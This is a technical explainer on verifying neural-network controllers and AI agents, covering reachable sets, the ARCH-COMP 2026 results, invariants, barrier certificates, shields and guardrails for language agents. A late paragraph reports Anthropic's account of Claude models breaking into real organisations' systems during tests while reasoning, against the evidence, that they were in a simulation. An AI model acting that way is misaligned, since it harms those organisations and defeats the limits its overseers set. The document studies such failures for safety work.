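A computer cannot store an arbitrary set of states, so each tool works with a family of shapes. The simplest is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Boxes are fast to compute with but handle rotation badly. If the states start in a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the dynamics rotate them by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. Each later step starts from the previous box, so the width grows by a factor of √2 every time. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

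A zonotope avoids this. It consists of a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A program can rotate a zonotope without adding excess by rotating the centre and the directions. The state and action can also share factors, which preserves the link between them. In the earlier example, we can write x = β, with β between −1 and 1. The command is then u = −0.5β, and the sum x + u is exactly 0.5β because both terms contain the same β.

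Zonotopes have flat sides and are symmetric about their centre, while nonlinear dynamics bend sets into curves. Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, allow products and powers of the factors. For instance, the points (β, β²) trace part of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can match. But the number of terms grows at every step, so the program must regularly merge some of them to keep the computation manageable, and each merger adds excess.

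Taylor models, another way to represent curved sets, combine a polynomial with an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial is a truncated Taylor series, which is most accurate at the centre of the set and can become useless towards the edges. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of 1/(1 + x²), whose Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −1 and 1. On a wider interval, adding terms makes the error larger. The Taylor series of sigmoid functions, which neural networks use as smooth switches, also converge only within a limited range, which narrows as the switch gets sharper.

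Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor series, which is fitted at the centre of an interval, with Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the bound from a degree-10 Taylor polynomial and its error interval is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev bound is 1.3 times as wide. They also ran both methods on two closed loops for 100 steps, with everything else equal. Both loops used smooth formulas for damping, not neural networks. The Taylor sets diverged at step 17 in one loop and step 21 in the other. The Chebyshev sets stayed small for all 100 steps, which was enough to prove both the safety rule and the goal. None of the six cases in the same comparison could be proved with boxes.

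The practical gain is smaller than these examples suggest. Xie and Alanwar also measured the widest starting set each method could handle. Chebyshev polynomials allowed a set up to 22% wider on most systems, and 25% to 67% wider on one problem with neural controllers. Beyond that, the limit was the excess from storing and merging the sets, which is the same for both kinds of polynomial.

### Splitting the starting set

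All these approximations are more accurate when the set is small, so a verifier can split the starting set into pieces, as it would split the inputs of a single network, and analyze the pieces in parallel.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of uncertain state variables. With six variables, cutting each one's range in half gives 64 pieces, and cutting each into quarters gives 4,096. Tools are therefore designed to split only where doing so makes the result more precise. Everett and colleagues bisect the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the states seen in simulated runs, because that set probably includes the most states the system can't reach.

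Some tools need to split the starting set into many more pieces than others for the same problem. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring for 20 seconds. JuliaReach divided the starting set into 240 boxes. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, needed 12, and CORA reported no splitting.

A verifier can also split the states at a later step, when the set has spread out. CLIPPER does this, splitting either a state or a neuron, depending on which should improve the final bound more. On two problems with 96 pieces each, splitting later states as well as the starting set made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone.

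### Working backward from the unsafe states

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes which earlier states lead into it. Without a neural network, this is often no harder than computing forward reachability, but a network is difficult to run in reverse. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, and the network's weight matrices may have no inverse. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by testing grid points, but this becomes impractical with many state variables.

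Everett and colleagues found a way to use forward bounds for the backward calculation. Suppose the system is again x′ = x + u, the unsafe states lie between 3 and 4, and commands can range from −5 to 5. The verifier first ignores the controller and finds the states from which some permitted command would reach the unsafe set, which are those between −2 and 9. It then bounds the network over that range, which might give −0.5x ± 0.1 as before. Finally, it keeps only the states from which a command within those bounds leads into the unsafe set, which are those between 5.8 and 8.2. The true answer for u = −0.5x is 6 to 8.

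To prove safety, the verifier must compute a set that contains every dangerous state, even if it also includes some safe ones. A set used to prove that the system reaches a goal may include only states from which it is certain to do so, even if some of those are left out. In the example, x must lie between 6.2 and 7.8 for every command within the bounds to lead into the interval from 3 to 4.

Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, applied backward reachability to a ground vehicle and two obstacles. They computed a set that contains every state from which the controller would drive the vehicle into an obstacle within 2 seconds. While the vehicle is moving, software can check whether its current state lies in that set. Splitting the range of earlier states tightened the bounds at each step, but the overestimate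 from steps nearer the collision remained. Splitting the obstacle region as well reduced the error almost tenfold for the same computing time.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine the two directions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. For a simple car model with a horizon of 50 steps, they computed 47 steps forward from the start and 3 backward from the target. Proving that the car avoids the unsafe states requires that no forward set touches those states and that the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets. The backward steps replace the last forward steps, where the excess is greatest. But backward steps take longer to compute. On the cart problem, which forward analysis alone finished in 2 to 3 seconds, the combined method took about 3 to 5 times as long.

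### What the tools proved in 2026

The four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026, which published its results in July, were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and the Georgia Institute of Technology's immrax. They ran on the same hardware and attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or rules. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives proof times for six of the problems.

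| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

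The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, starts with its position and velocity uncertain by up to 0.4 in each direction and must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's sets were too loose to prove it, but it succeeded when the uncertainty was 0.004 in each direction. That starting set has a trillionth of the original volume, since each of the six variables shrinks by a factor of 100.

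The navigation problem shows that training can make a controller much easier to verify. A robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the other robustly, by representing uncertainty about the robot's state as a set and adjusting the weights to suit the whole set. CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640.

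In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance between them shrinks. The problem has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, and simulated runs are stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. They attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear safety rule in the competition.

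A further reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to its speed limit. In the worst corner of the starting set, it is already moving at 0.396 m/s and the limit there is 0.403 m/s, so overestimating its speed by less than 2% is enough to cross the limit. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting speeds, it found a proof in 7 seconds.

Showing that a controller violates its rule is often much easier than proving that it complies. One double pendulum controller violates its rule when every state variable starts at its highest value, and JuliaReach confirmed this in 0.4 seconds. The competition labels this controller "more robust", but it has to satisfy a stricter rule.

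### When the assumed environment changes the verdict

VerticalCAS, a version of the altitude-based collision avoidance system, uses nine networks. In the competition, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. The network advises the pilot to climb or descend, but the pilot chooses the acceleration within limits. The rule should hold for every permitted acceleration. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the competition also allows the assumption that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

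At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the system for the middle acceleration and found a violation for the worst one. The resulting separations differ by only a few feet. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network calls for upward acceleration from the first second. An ordinary climb advisory permits accelerations from 8.05 to 10.7 feet per second squared. With the middle value, 9.4, the separation after one, two and three seconds is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet. With the lowest value, it is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, and the last of these breaks the rule.

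Both tools verified the system at 19.5 feet per second under both simplifications, but these results do not cover every pilot. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may not be the most dangerous over ten seconds, because a different position can lead the network to give different advice later. A pilot may also vary the acceleration from one second to the next.

The single pendulum shows that the timing of commands also matters. A network applies torque to a pendulum that starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian during the period from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller meets this requirement when the network issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax cannot model sample-and-hold control, in which each command is held until the next, so it models the network as updating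 its command continuously. The same controller then fails, because a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

*Closing the Loop* uses a third model of the same pendulum, which replaces continuous motion with Euler steps. Each step moves the state in a straight line for 0.05 seconds at the rate of change it had when the step began, so a pendulum that is gaining speed towards upright arrives slightly late. The rule fails in this model as well. Two of the cart controllers also satisfy their rule in continuous time but break it with Euler steps of half a second.

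These verdicts do not contradict each other, because each concerns a different closed loop. The proof relevant to deployment is the one for the loop whose timing matches the hardware.

### Larger networks and longer horizons

The networks in ARCH-COMP are far smaller than those that verifiers can handle in isolation, partly because a closed loop runs its network repeatedly. The quadrotor's network has only 192 neurons in its hidden layers, but it runs 50 times in 5 seconds, so an analysis that keeps all the links between steps has to cover 9,600 neurons and the equations that connect those steps. In the CartPole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by issuing a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a 10-second run. Most of the tools failed on this problem.

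*Closing the Loop* treats the whole run as one large network, in which copies of the controller alternate with the equations of motion. CLIPPER can then use graphics processors to run the bounding and splitting methods that work for single networks. CLIPPER finished a 50-step proof on the simple car model in 79 seconds. Two earlier tools that encode the problem for a general-purpose optimiser took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, also passes the controller and the equations of motion to a network verifier as a single function.

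CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 ARCH-COMP problems in their Euler-step versions, more than any of the five other tools compared. Six results were proofs, and four were reachable sets for systems that violate their specification. CORA produced results for eight problems. No tool could verify the Euler-step versions of the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft, although CORA and CROWN-Reach had proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time. CORA's zonotopes did better on problems where the set rotates, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes.

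Akinwande and colleagues tested how computation time grows with network size by training controllers with half as many neurons as the ARCH-COMP networks, the same number, and twice as many. For the largest car controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while the combined forward and backward method took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoids the unsafe states. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, forward analysis took 6,980 seconds with the smallest network and 7,223 seconds with the largest, so most of the time seems to be spent on the equations of motion rather than the network.

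Progress on the standard problems has been slow recently. The 2026 competition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools verified, falsified and left undecided almost the same cases as the year before. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the software.

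### What a positive verdict covers

All four tools verified the cruise control problem, though immrax's result assumes continuous feedback. With sample-and-hold control, the proof covers infinitely many starting states, every moment of the 5 seconds and every command the network gives in that time.

The proof also assumes that the network receives exact positions and speeds, that both cars follow the stated equations, and that the lead car brakes as commanded. For a controller that receives only camera images, it would need a model of the camera too. The proof does not apply if the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² or starts 60 m ahead, and it covers only the first five seconds.

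A proof for a time-stepped model also leaves out the error of each time step and the system's motion between steps. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the formula that advances the state from one step to the next. To extend such a certificate to a physical system in continuous time, a verifier must add a bound on the error and a set that covers the motion. Existing software can compute both.

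The starting set is also worth checking, because developers sometimes shrink it until a proof succeeds. The competition's table lists CORA's CartPole result as "verified" with an asterisk. The proof covers 40% of the original range in each of the four state variables, which is less than 3% of the starting states by volume.

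## Conditions that every step preserves

An invariant is a condition on the state that holds at the start of a run and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds for as long as the run lasts. A proof by reachable sets usually covers only a finite horizon. Proving that every step preserves the condition requires considering only one step, but from every state that satisfies the condition. Invariants are the main way to get an outcome guarantee from checks on individual steps.

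### The induction argument

Let I be the set of states that satisfy the condition, and A(x) the set of actions permitted in state x. The argument has four requirements:

1. Every starting state lies in I.
2. From any state x in I, every action in A(x) leads to a state in I, whichever of the allowed-for responses the environment gives.
3. No state in I is unsafe.
4. For every state x in I, A(x) contains at least one action.

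The run starts in I. If it is in I at step t, the controller has a permitted action to choose, and the state at step t + 1 is again in I. By induction the run is in I at every step, so it never enters an unsafe state.

The proof needs all four. A car that starts 40 m from an obstacle at 30 m/s will hit it whatever rule it follows, because it needs 75 m to stop. If even one environment response leads out of I, the run continues from a state that the proof doesn't cover. A condition can also hold throughout a run without excluding harm. In the shopping experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the cart never costs more than $500, but the budget is $50.

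The need for at least one permitted action is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a filter that rejects every action appears to preserve any condition. A car keeps moving when its controller sends no acceptable command. It either coasts or repeats the last command, and the safety check has to cover that action too.

The condition usually has to be stronger than "no harm so far". For the shopping cart, a suitable condition is that removing the k most expensive items would bring the total to $50 or less, where k is the number of removals left. Removing the most expensive item always preserves this condition, so a permitted action exists until k reaches zero, at which point the cart is within budget. The $14.47 item would have been a permitted first removal, because removing the four most expensive remaining items would then have brought the total to $40.94. Removing it third, as in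 the failed run, broke the condition. A fixed list of forbidden actions could not capture this, because the same removal can be acceptable in one state and put the budget out of reach in another.

### Repairing the braking rule

The car with the certified brake crashed because its rule used a fixed distance of 50 m. A better condition is that the gap d to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance:

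d ≥ v²/(2a).

Braking at rate a for a time t lowers the speed to v − at and uses up vt − at²/2 of the gap. The stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, since

v²/(2a) − (v − at)²/(2a) = vt − at²/2.

Full braking therefore preserves the condition from every state that satisfies it, so a permitted action always exists. The condition rules out a crash because, when the gap is zero, it holds only if the speed is also zero.

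Other actions use up some of the margin. If the controller issues a command every τ seconds, holding the speed for one period reduces the gap by vτ and leaves the stopping distance unchanged. The controller may therefore hold the speed only if d is at least v²/(2a) + vτ. At 30 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and a period of 0.1 s, this threshold is 75 + 3 = 78 m, and the car must brake when the gap is below it. This assumes that the car never accelerates. If it may accelerate at 3 m/s², it travels farther during the period and ends it at a higher speed, so the threshold rises to about 79.5 m.

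On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the car needs 900/8 = 112.5 m to stop. The controller still starts braking only when the gap is between 75 and 78 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, as fast as it did under the original rule on a dry road. The controller follows the rule at every step, but the condition fails within about a third of a second because the environment responds in a way the proof did not cover. In the first 0.1 s of braking, the car travels 3 m, while the stopping distance calculated for a dry road shrinks by only 2 m.

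Setting a = 4 fixes the rule for both roads, because braking harder than assumed only leaves more room. However, the car then starts to brake 37.5 m earlier than necessary on dry roads.

### Control-invariant sets

The braking rule works because its condition describes a control-invariant set. *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (2023) defines this as a set of states in which every state has an available action that keeps the next state in the set. If the environment can respond in several ways, the action must keep the system in the set under all of them.

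*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no controller can ensure safety for all time from a state outside the largest such set that contains no unsafe state. Inside this set, a filter can permit every action whose possible results all lie in the set, and it must forbid the rest. For the car, the set consists of all states with d ≥ v²/(2a), because from any other state even full braking ends in a crash.

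Few systems have such a simple formula. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computation needed to find the largest set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. The survey also describes predictive safety filters, which avoid computing the whole set. At each step, the filter looks for a backup plan that leads from the current state to a small set already known to be invariant. For the car, the filter would check that full braking stops the car in time, since a stopped car can stay where it is.

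### Barrier certificates

A set with a curved boundary in many dimensions is hard to store, but a single function B can describe it, with the boundary at B = 0. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions under which B is a barrier certificate for a system that moves continuously according to fixed equations:

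- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is decreasing as the system moves.

A run from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which is impossible because B is decreasing at the crossing point. To check the third condition, we multiply the gradient of B by the equations of motion, which gives the rate at which B changes. This doesn't require solving the equations or simulating a run.

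For a car braking at a constant 6 m/s², B = v²/10 − d works as long as the car is moving. As the gap d closes, v²/10 falls at a rate of 1.2v and −d rises at a rate of v, so B falls at a rate of 0.2v.

A control barrier function extends this to a system whose commands have not yet been chosen. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite sign convention, with B ≥ 0 in the states the system should stay in. In each of these states, at least one available command must keep B from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. Under such commands, the system can approach the boundary only more and more slowly, and B cannot fall any further at the boundary itself. The states with B ≥ 0 then form a control-invariant set.

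### Learning a barrier, then verifying it

Finding B by hand is difficult, so researchers now often train a neural network to represent it. Training covers only sampled states, and a network that meets the conditions at every sampled state may still violate them elsewhere, so a verifier must check the conditions everywhere. The check concerns one function over a set of inputs, so the bounding and splitting methods for single networks apply, but they must also bound the network's gradient.

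Vertovec and colleagues extended linear relaxation to gradients. For a barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons, their method finished a proof in 1.7 seconds, while an older general-purpose solver took more than 10 minutes. Their method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while the older solver ran out of time. Their hardest problem took 36 minutes and required three million regions.

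In many tools, a learner proposes a barrier, a verifier searches the whole state space for violations, and any violations it finds become new training data for the learner. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) applies this loop to systems that have recorded data but no known formula. A proof for such systems needs some assumption about how they behave between the recorded points.

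Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine learning and verifying. They compute the training error, or loss, from guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. On each of 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, training succeeded from all ten random starting points. For a system with eight variables, it took 1 second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between learning and verifying, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. FOSSIL was much faster on some of the small systems. Success also depended on the network, since one with a single layer never produced a certificate for one of the two-variable systems.

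In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) used a verified set to filter the steering commands of a one-tenth-scale race car. They trained a network V with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, where V ≤ 0 marks the states to stay in. A solver then proved that all these states lie within the free corridor, and that a simple backup controller, which steers towards the middle, always takes the car from one such state to another. While the car drives, a filter predicts the state that each steering command would lead to. If V ≤ 0 there, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup controller steers for that step.

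In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed every time with the main controller alone and four times with the backup alone. It never crashed with the filter, although the filter overrode 58% of the commands on average. With the filter, the car also drove around six obstacles on a real track.

The backup's four crashes show that the proof did not fully apply to the simulation. The backup could not have crashed if the car had started in the certified set and moved as the verified model does. That model assumes exact dynamics and a corridor of constant width, whereas the simulation included changing corridors, sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The filter also brakes if the predicted state falls outside the set, and the proof does not cover braking. The five runs without a crash are therefore test results that the proof did not guarantee.

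A system can stay in a safe set and never reach its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filtered controller that sometimes gets stuck at the edge of the safe set. Further training of the controller removed the points where it got stuck.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so the controller tries harmful actions before it learns to avoid them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield, computed before training, that filters the controller's actions during both training and use. The shield can either give the controller a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the controller has chosen it.

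Their algorithm treats the task as a game between the controller and the environment. Developers supply a safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified model with finitely many states that includes every response the environment might give. The algorithm starts with all states that do not yet break the rule. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the run out of the set, whatever the controller does, until no such state remains. Each remaining state therefore has at least one action that keeps the run in the set, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

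One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it may close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres before it may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

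Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car moves 3 pixels per step, and the shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without it, which was still crashing at the end of training.

A shielded run can provably break the rule only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. For example, if a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the environment model automatically and can compute a shield against an adversary. The paper's environments are grid games whose rules already exist as code, so an exact model is easy to obtain.

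### Two copies of a file

The induction argument also applies to software. Suppose an agent cleans up a storage system and must never destroy the last copy of a dataset. The invariant is that at least one copy exists, and the rule is to delete a copy only if another exists. Each permitted deletion therefore leaves at least one copy. The agent can always choose to delete nothing, so it never runs out of permitted actions.

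This proof assumes that n stays the same between the check and the deletion. Suppose two agents list the folder at the same moment and both see copies A and B. The first agent deletes A because B exists, and the second deletes B because its listing still shows A. The dataset is then gone, even though both agents followed the rule as far as they could tell. A single agent can cause the same loss by sending both deletions at once on the basis of one listing.

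Checking again just before deleting makes the accident rarer but cannot rule it out, because the other agent may act after the second check. The reliable solution is to make the check and the deletion one operation, in which the storage system locks the folder, counts the copies, deletes one if there are at least two, and releases the lock. The second agent's request then fails because only one copy remains. A rule system that inspects tool calls can enforce this too, but only if every deletion passes through it and nothing else can happen between its check and the deletion.

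Another option is a safety margin, like the extra 3 m in the braking rule. If exactly two agents can delete files, and each makes a fresh listing before every deletion, requiring three copies in the listing is enough. After one agent lists three copies, the other can delete only one before the first agent acts, because its next listing shows two and it must stop. This argument fails if a third agent, or a person working by hand, also deletes files.

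### A learned guardrail for language agents

For most of what a language agent does, nobody has written down a suitable invariant. Pandya and colleagues train a guardrail to learn one from the outcomes of simulated runs. Designers first define a margin for each state, which is negative if the state is a failure. In a driving task, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a state x is the smallest margin the run will reach if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

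V(x) = max over policies of (min over t of the margin at step t).

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The guardrail learns a score for each action that estimates the smallest safety margin the agent will have if it takes that action now and then acts as safely as it can. If the proposed action's score is positive, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

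The guardrail is a small language model with about a billion parameters that takes the same kind of text descriptions as the agent. When its fallback actions alone steered the car, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the exact coordinates succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% of runs on the same task. In the shopping task, the guardrail and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, and three untrained Llama models each kept four or five.

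Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrail to filter the actions of three Llama models in the driving task, and it gave the highest success rate with each. One alternative, a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, could stop the simulation before a crash, but this did not help the car reach its goal. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for the car to steer away. The monitor checked only whether the next state was a crash, but the induction argument requires a next state from which the car can still avoid crashing.

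In another test, the guardrail could only give advice to a driver, played by a second language model. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so its task was to persuade the driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Because the driver can ignore any advice, the guardrail may have no action that keeps the car safe.

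These results are not a proof, because training never establishes that the learned condition holds after every permitted step. In the driving task, the guardrail flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed. It let the rest through because it overestimated its ability to recover. The induction argument fails if such errors occur, since a run that leaves the safe set even once may be impossible to recover.

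Even perfect training would not guarantee safety in an unpredictable environment, because the formula averages over possible next states. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a value of 3 and one with a value of −1, the average is 1, so the action counts as safe even though it leads to failure half the time. Pandya and colleagues note that control theory has a worst-case version of the formula, which would reject this action.

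Clement and colleagues also started from a learned function, but it had 64 hidden neurons, and a solver could check it together with a model of the car. A similar proof for the guardrail would have to bound a language model's output for every text it might read, and would need a formal model of how websites or drivers respond. Training the guardrail requires only a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, but Pandya and colleagues say that many agent tasks lack one.

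## Describing the environment

A proof about the learned guardrail would need an environment model, which is a formal description of the websites or drivers. For a car, the model may be a few equations of motion. For a language agent, somebody has to decide which facts about a file store, a mailbox or a company matter for safety, and then list every way those facts can change.

### What the model has to contain

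Let s be a real situation in all its detail, and α(s) the abstraction that keeps only the facts relevant to safety. For each abstract state x and action a, the model gives a set F(x, a) of states that may come next. The model is sound if, whenever action a in situation s really leads to s′,

α(s′) is in F(α(s), a).

Every real run then has a counterpart in the model. If every harmful situation counts as unsafe in the model, and no run of the model reaches an unsafe state, then no real run ends in harm. As with reachable sets, including responses that the real environment never gives can only make the proof fail, but if the model omits a response that the environment can give, the guarantee may not hold for real runs.

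F must cover more than the immediate effect of an action. Some effects arrive several steps later or after the run has ended, so the state must record whatever is still pending. Other people and programs also act between the agent's steps, and they may change their behavior in response to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A failure rate measured before that change would no longer hold.

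The model also needs a set O(x) of the observations that the agent, or the software that checks it, may receive in state x. A rule can depend only on facts that the agent or that software can observe. The model also needs a mark on each state from which no action leads back, because a plan that relies on correcting mistakes fails there. Finally, it needs a stated domain, which is the set of conditions under which its designers have reason to believe that F and O are accurate.

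### A model for an agent that handles files

Suppose an agent works in a company's storage system and can read a file, write a file, or send a file to an address. The harm to prevent is someone outside the company obtaining confidential text.

A small model of the environment is enough for this. It records whether each file may contain confidential text, whether outsiders can open each file, and whether the agent has read confidential text during the run. A state is unsafe if outsiders can open a file that may contain confidential text.

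| Call | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Read file f | If f may contain confidential text, the agent has now read some |
| Write file f | If the agent has read confidential text, f may now contain it. If f is in a shared folder, outsiders can open f |
| Send file f | If the address is outside the company, outsiders can open f |

The rule blocks any write or send that would make both facts true of one file. Each permitted call then leads from a safe state to a safe state, and the agent can always stop, so the induction argument applies. The proof holds for any language model, whatever text it writes and whatever calls it requests.

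The model is conservative. After the agent sends a file to a customer, the model treats all later versions of that file as public too, although the customer has only the old copy. This blocks some harmless work.

Each row of the next table removes one part of the description and gives a run that the proof would then fail to cover.

| Left out | What happens | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A state variable: what the agent has read | It reads the salary list, writes a summary to a new file and sends that file to a customer | No confidential text leaves the company |
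| An effect of an action | "Read" also accepts web addresses. The agent requests an address that contains salary figures, and an outside server receives them | Reading is harmless |
| A delayed effect | At 2 a.m. a program copies the agent's private folder to a partner's server | The run causes no leak |
| Another actor | A colleague shares the folder an hour after the agent wrote to it | No outsider can open the file |
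| A limit on what the checker observes | A new contract has no label yet, so the checker treats it as ordinary | The rule protects every confidential file |
| An effect that nobody can undo | The agent sends the wrong file and then asks the recipient to delete it | Any mistake is repaired by the end of the run |
| The domain of the model | An update adds a tool that creates public links | Any claim about the agent's effects |

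Adding the missing part of the environment to the description doesn't always make the original claim hold. If colleagues may share any folder at any time, no rule for the agent can ensure that outsiders never open a file. The company must either stop colleagues from sharing the agent's folders or make a weaker claim, such as that the agent itself never exposes confidential text.

The model also can't support claims about facts it doesn't record. For example, writing to a file may destroy the only good version of a document, but the model doesn't record how many versions exist. If the storage system keeps old versions for 30 days, an overwrite can be undone during that time. To support that claim, a model would need to include the number of versions and their ages.

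A model's domain can also be wrong from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The test prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first concluded that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but a closer analysis found that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

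### Sets, probabilities, simulators and interfaces

Suppose a person now reviews every file before it leaves the company and usually notices confidential text. There are several ways to add this reviewer to the model.

A worst-case model allows the reviewer to approve or reject anything. A proof in this model holds even if the reviewer is tired or careless, but the review adds nothing to the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend worst-case sets for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and accurate. The verifier must then prove that the safety rule holds for every behaviour in the set. The width of the set matters, since the collision avoidance verdicts changed with the assumptions about the pilot.

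A probabilistic model assigns the reviewer an error rate. If the reviewer misses 1 confidential file in 50, and the agent submits ten such files a month, about 0.2 of them get through each month, or one every five months. This model accounts for the protection that review provides. But the error rate is measured on files that people wrote, and the reviewer may miss more of the agent's files, because a fluent summary by a language model may look less confidential than the spreadsheet it summarizes. A more careful model uses a range of error rates. If the reviewer misses between 1% and 10% of confidential files, the expected number of leaks is between 0.1 and 1 a month. Some methods estimate a full table of transition probabilities from logs, which requires the Markov property.

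A learned simulator replaces the written model with a trained one, such as a second language model that plays the reviewer, the colleagues and the customers. It can produce behaviour that no engineer would have thought to write down. But nobody can list what it leaves out, so finding no failures in simulated runs doesn't show that the set F is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models from 0 to 5 by the safety they would provide if they worked, and put a black-box simulator at level 1, just above having no explicit model. Level 2 is a learned collection of causal models, tested against models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have audited the causal models in full, and at level 4 there is a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the guarantee covers every possible world.

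One system can mix these levels. The proof for the file agent covers every text a file might contain, which resembles level 5, but relies on an ordinary description of the three tools.

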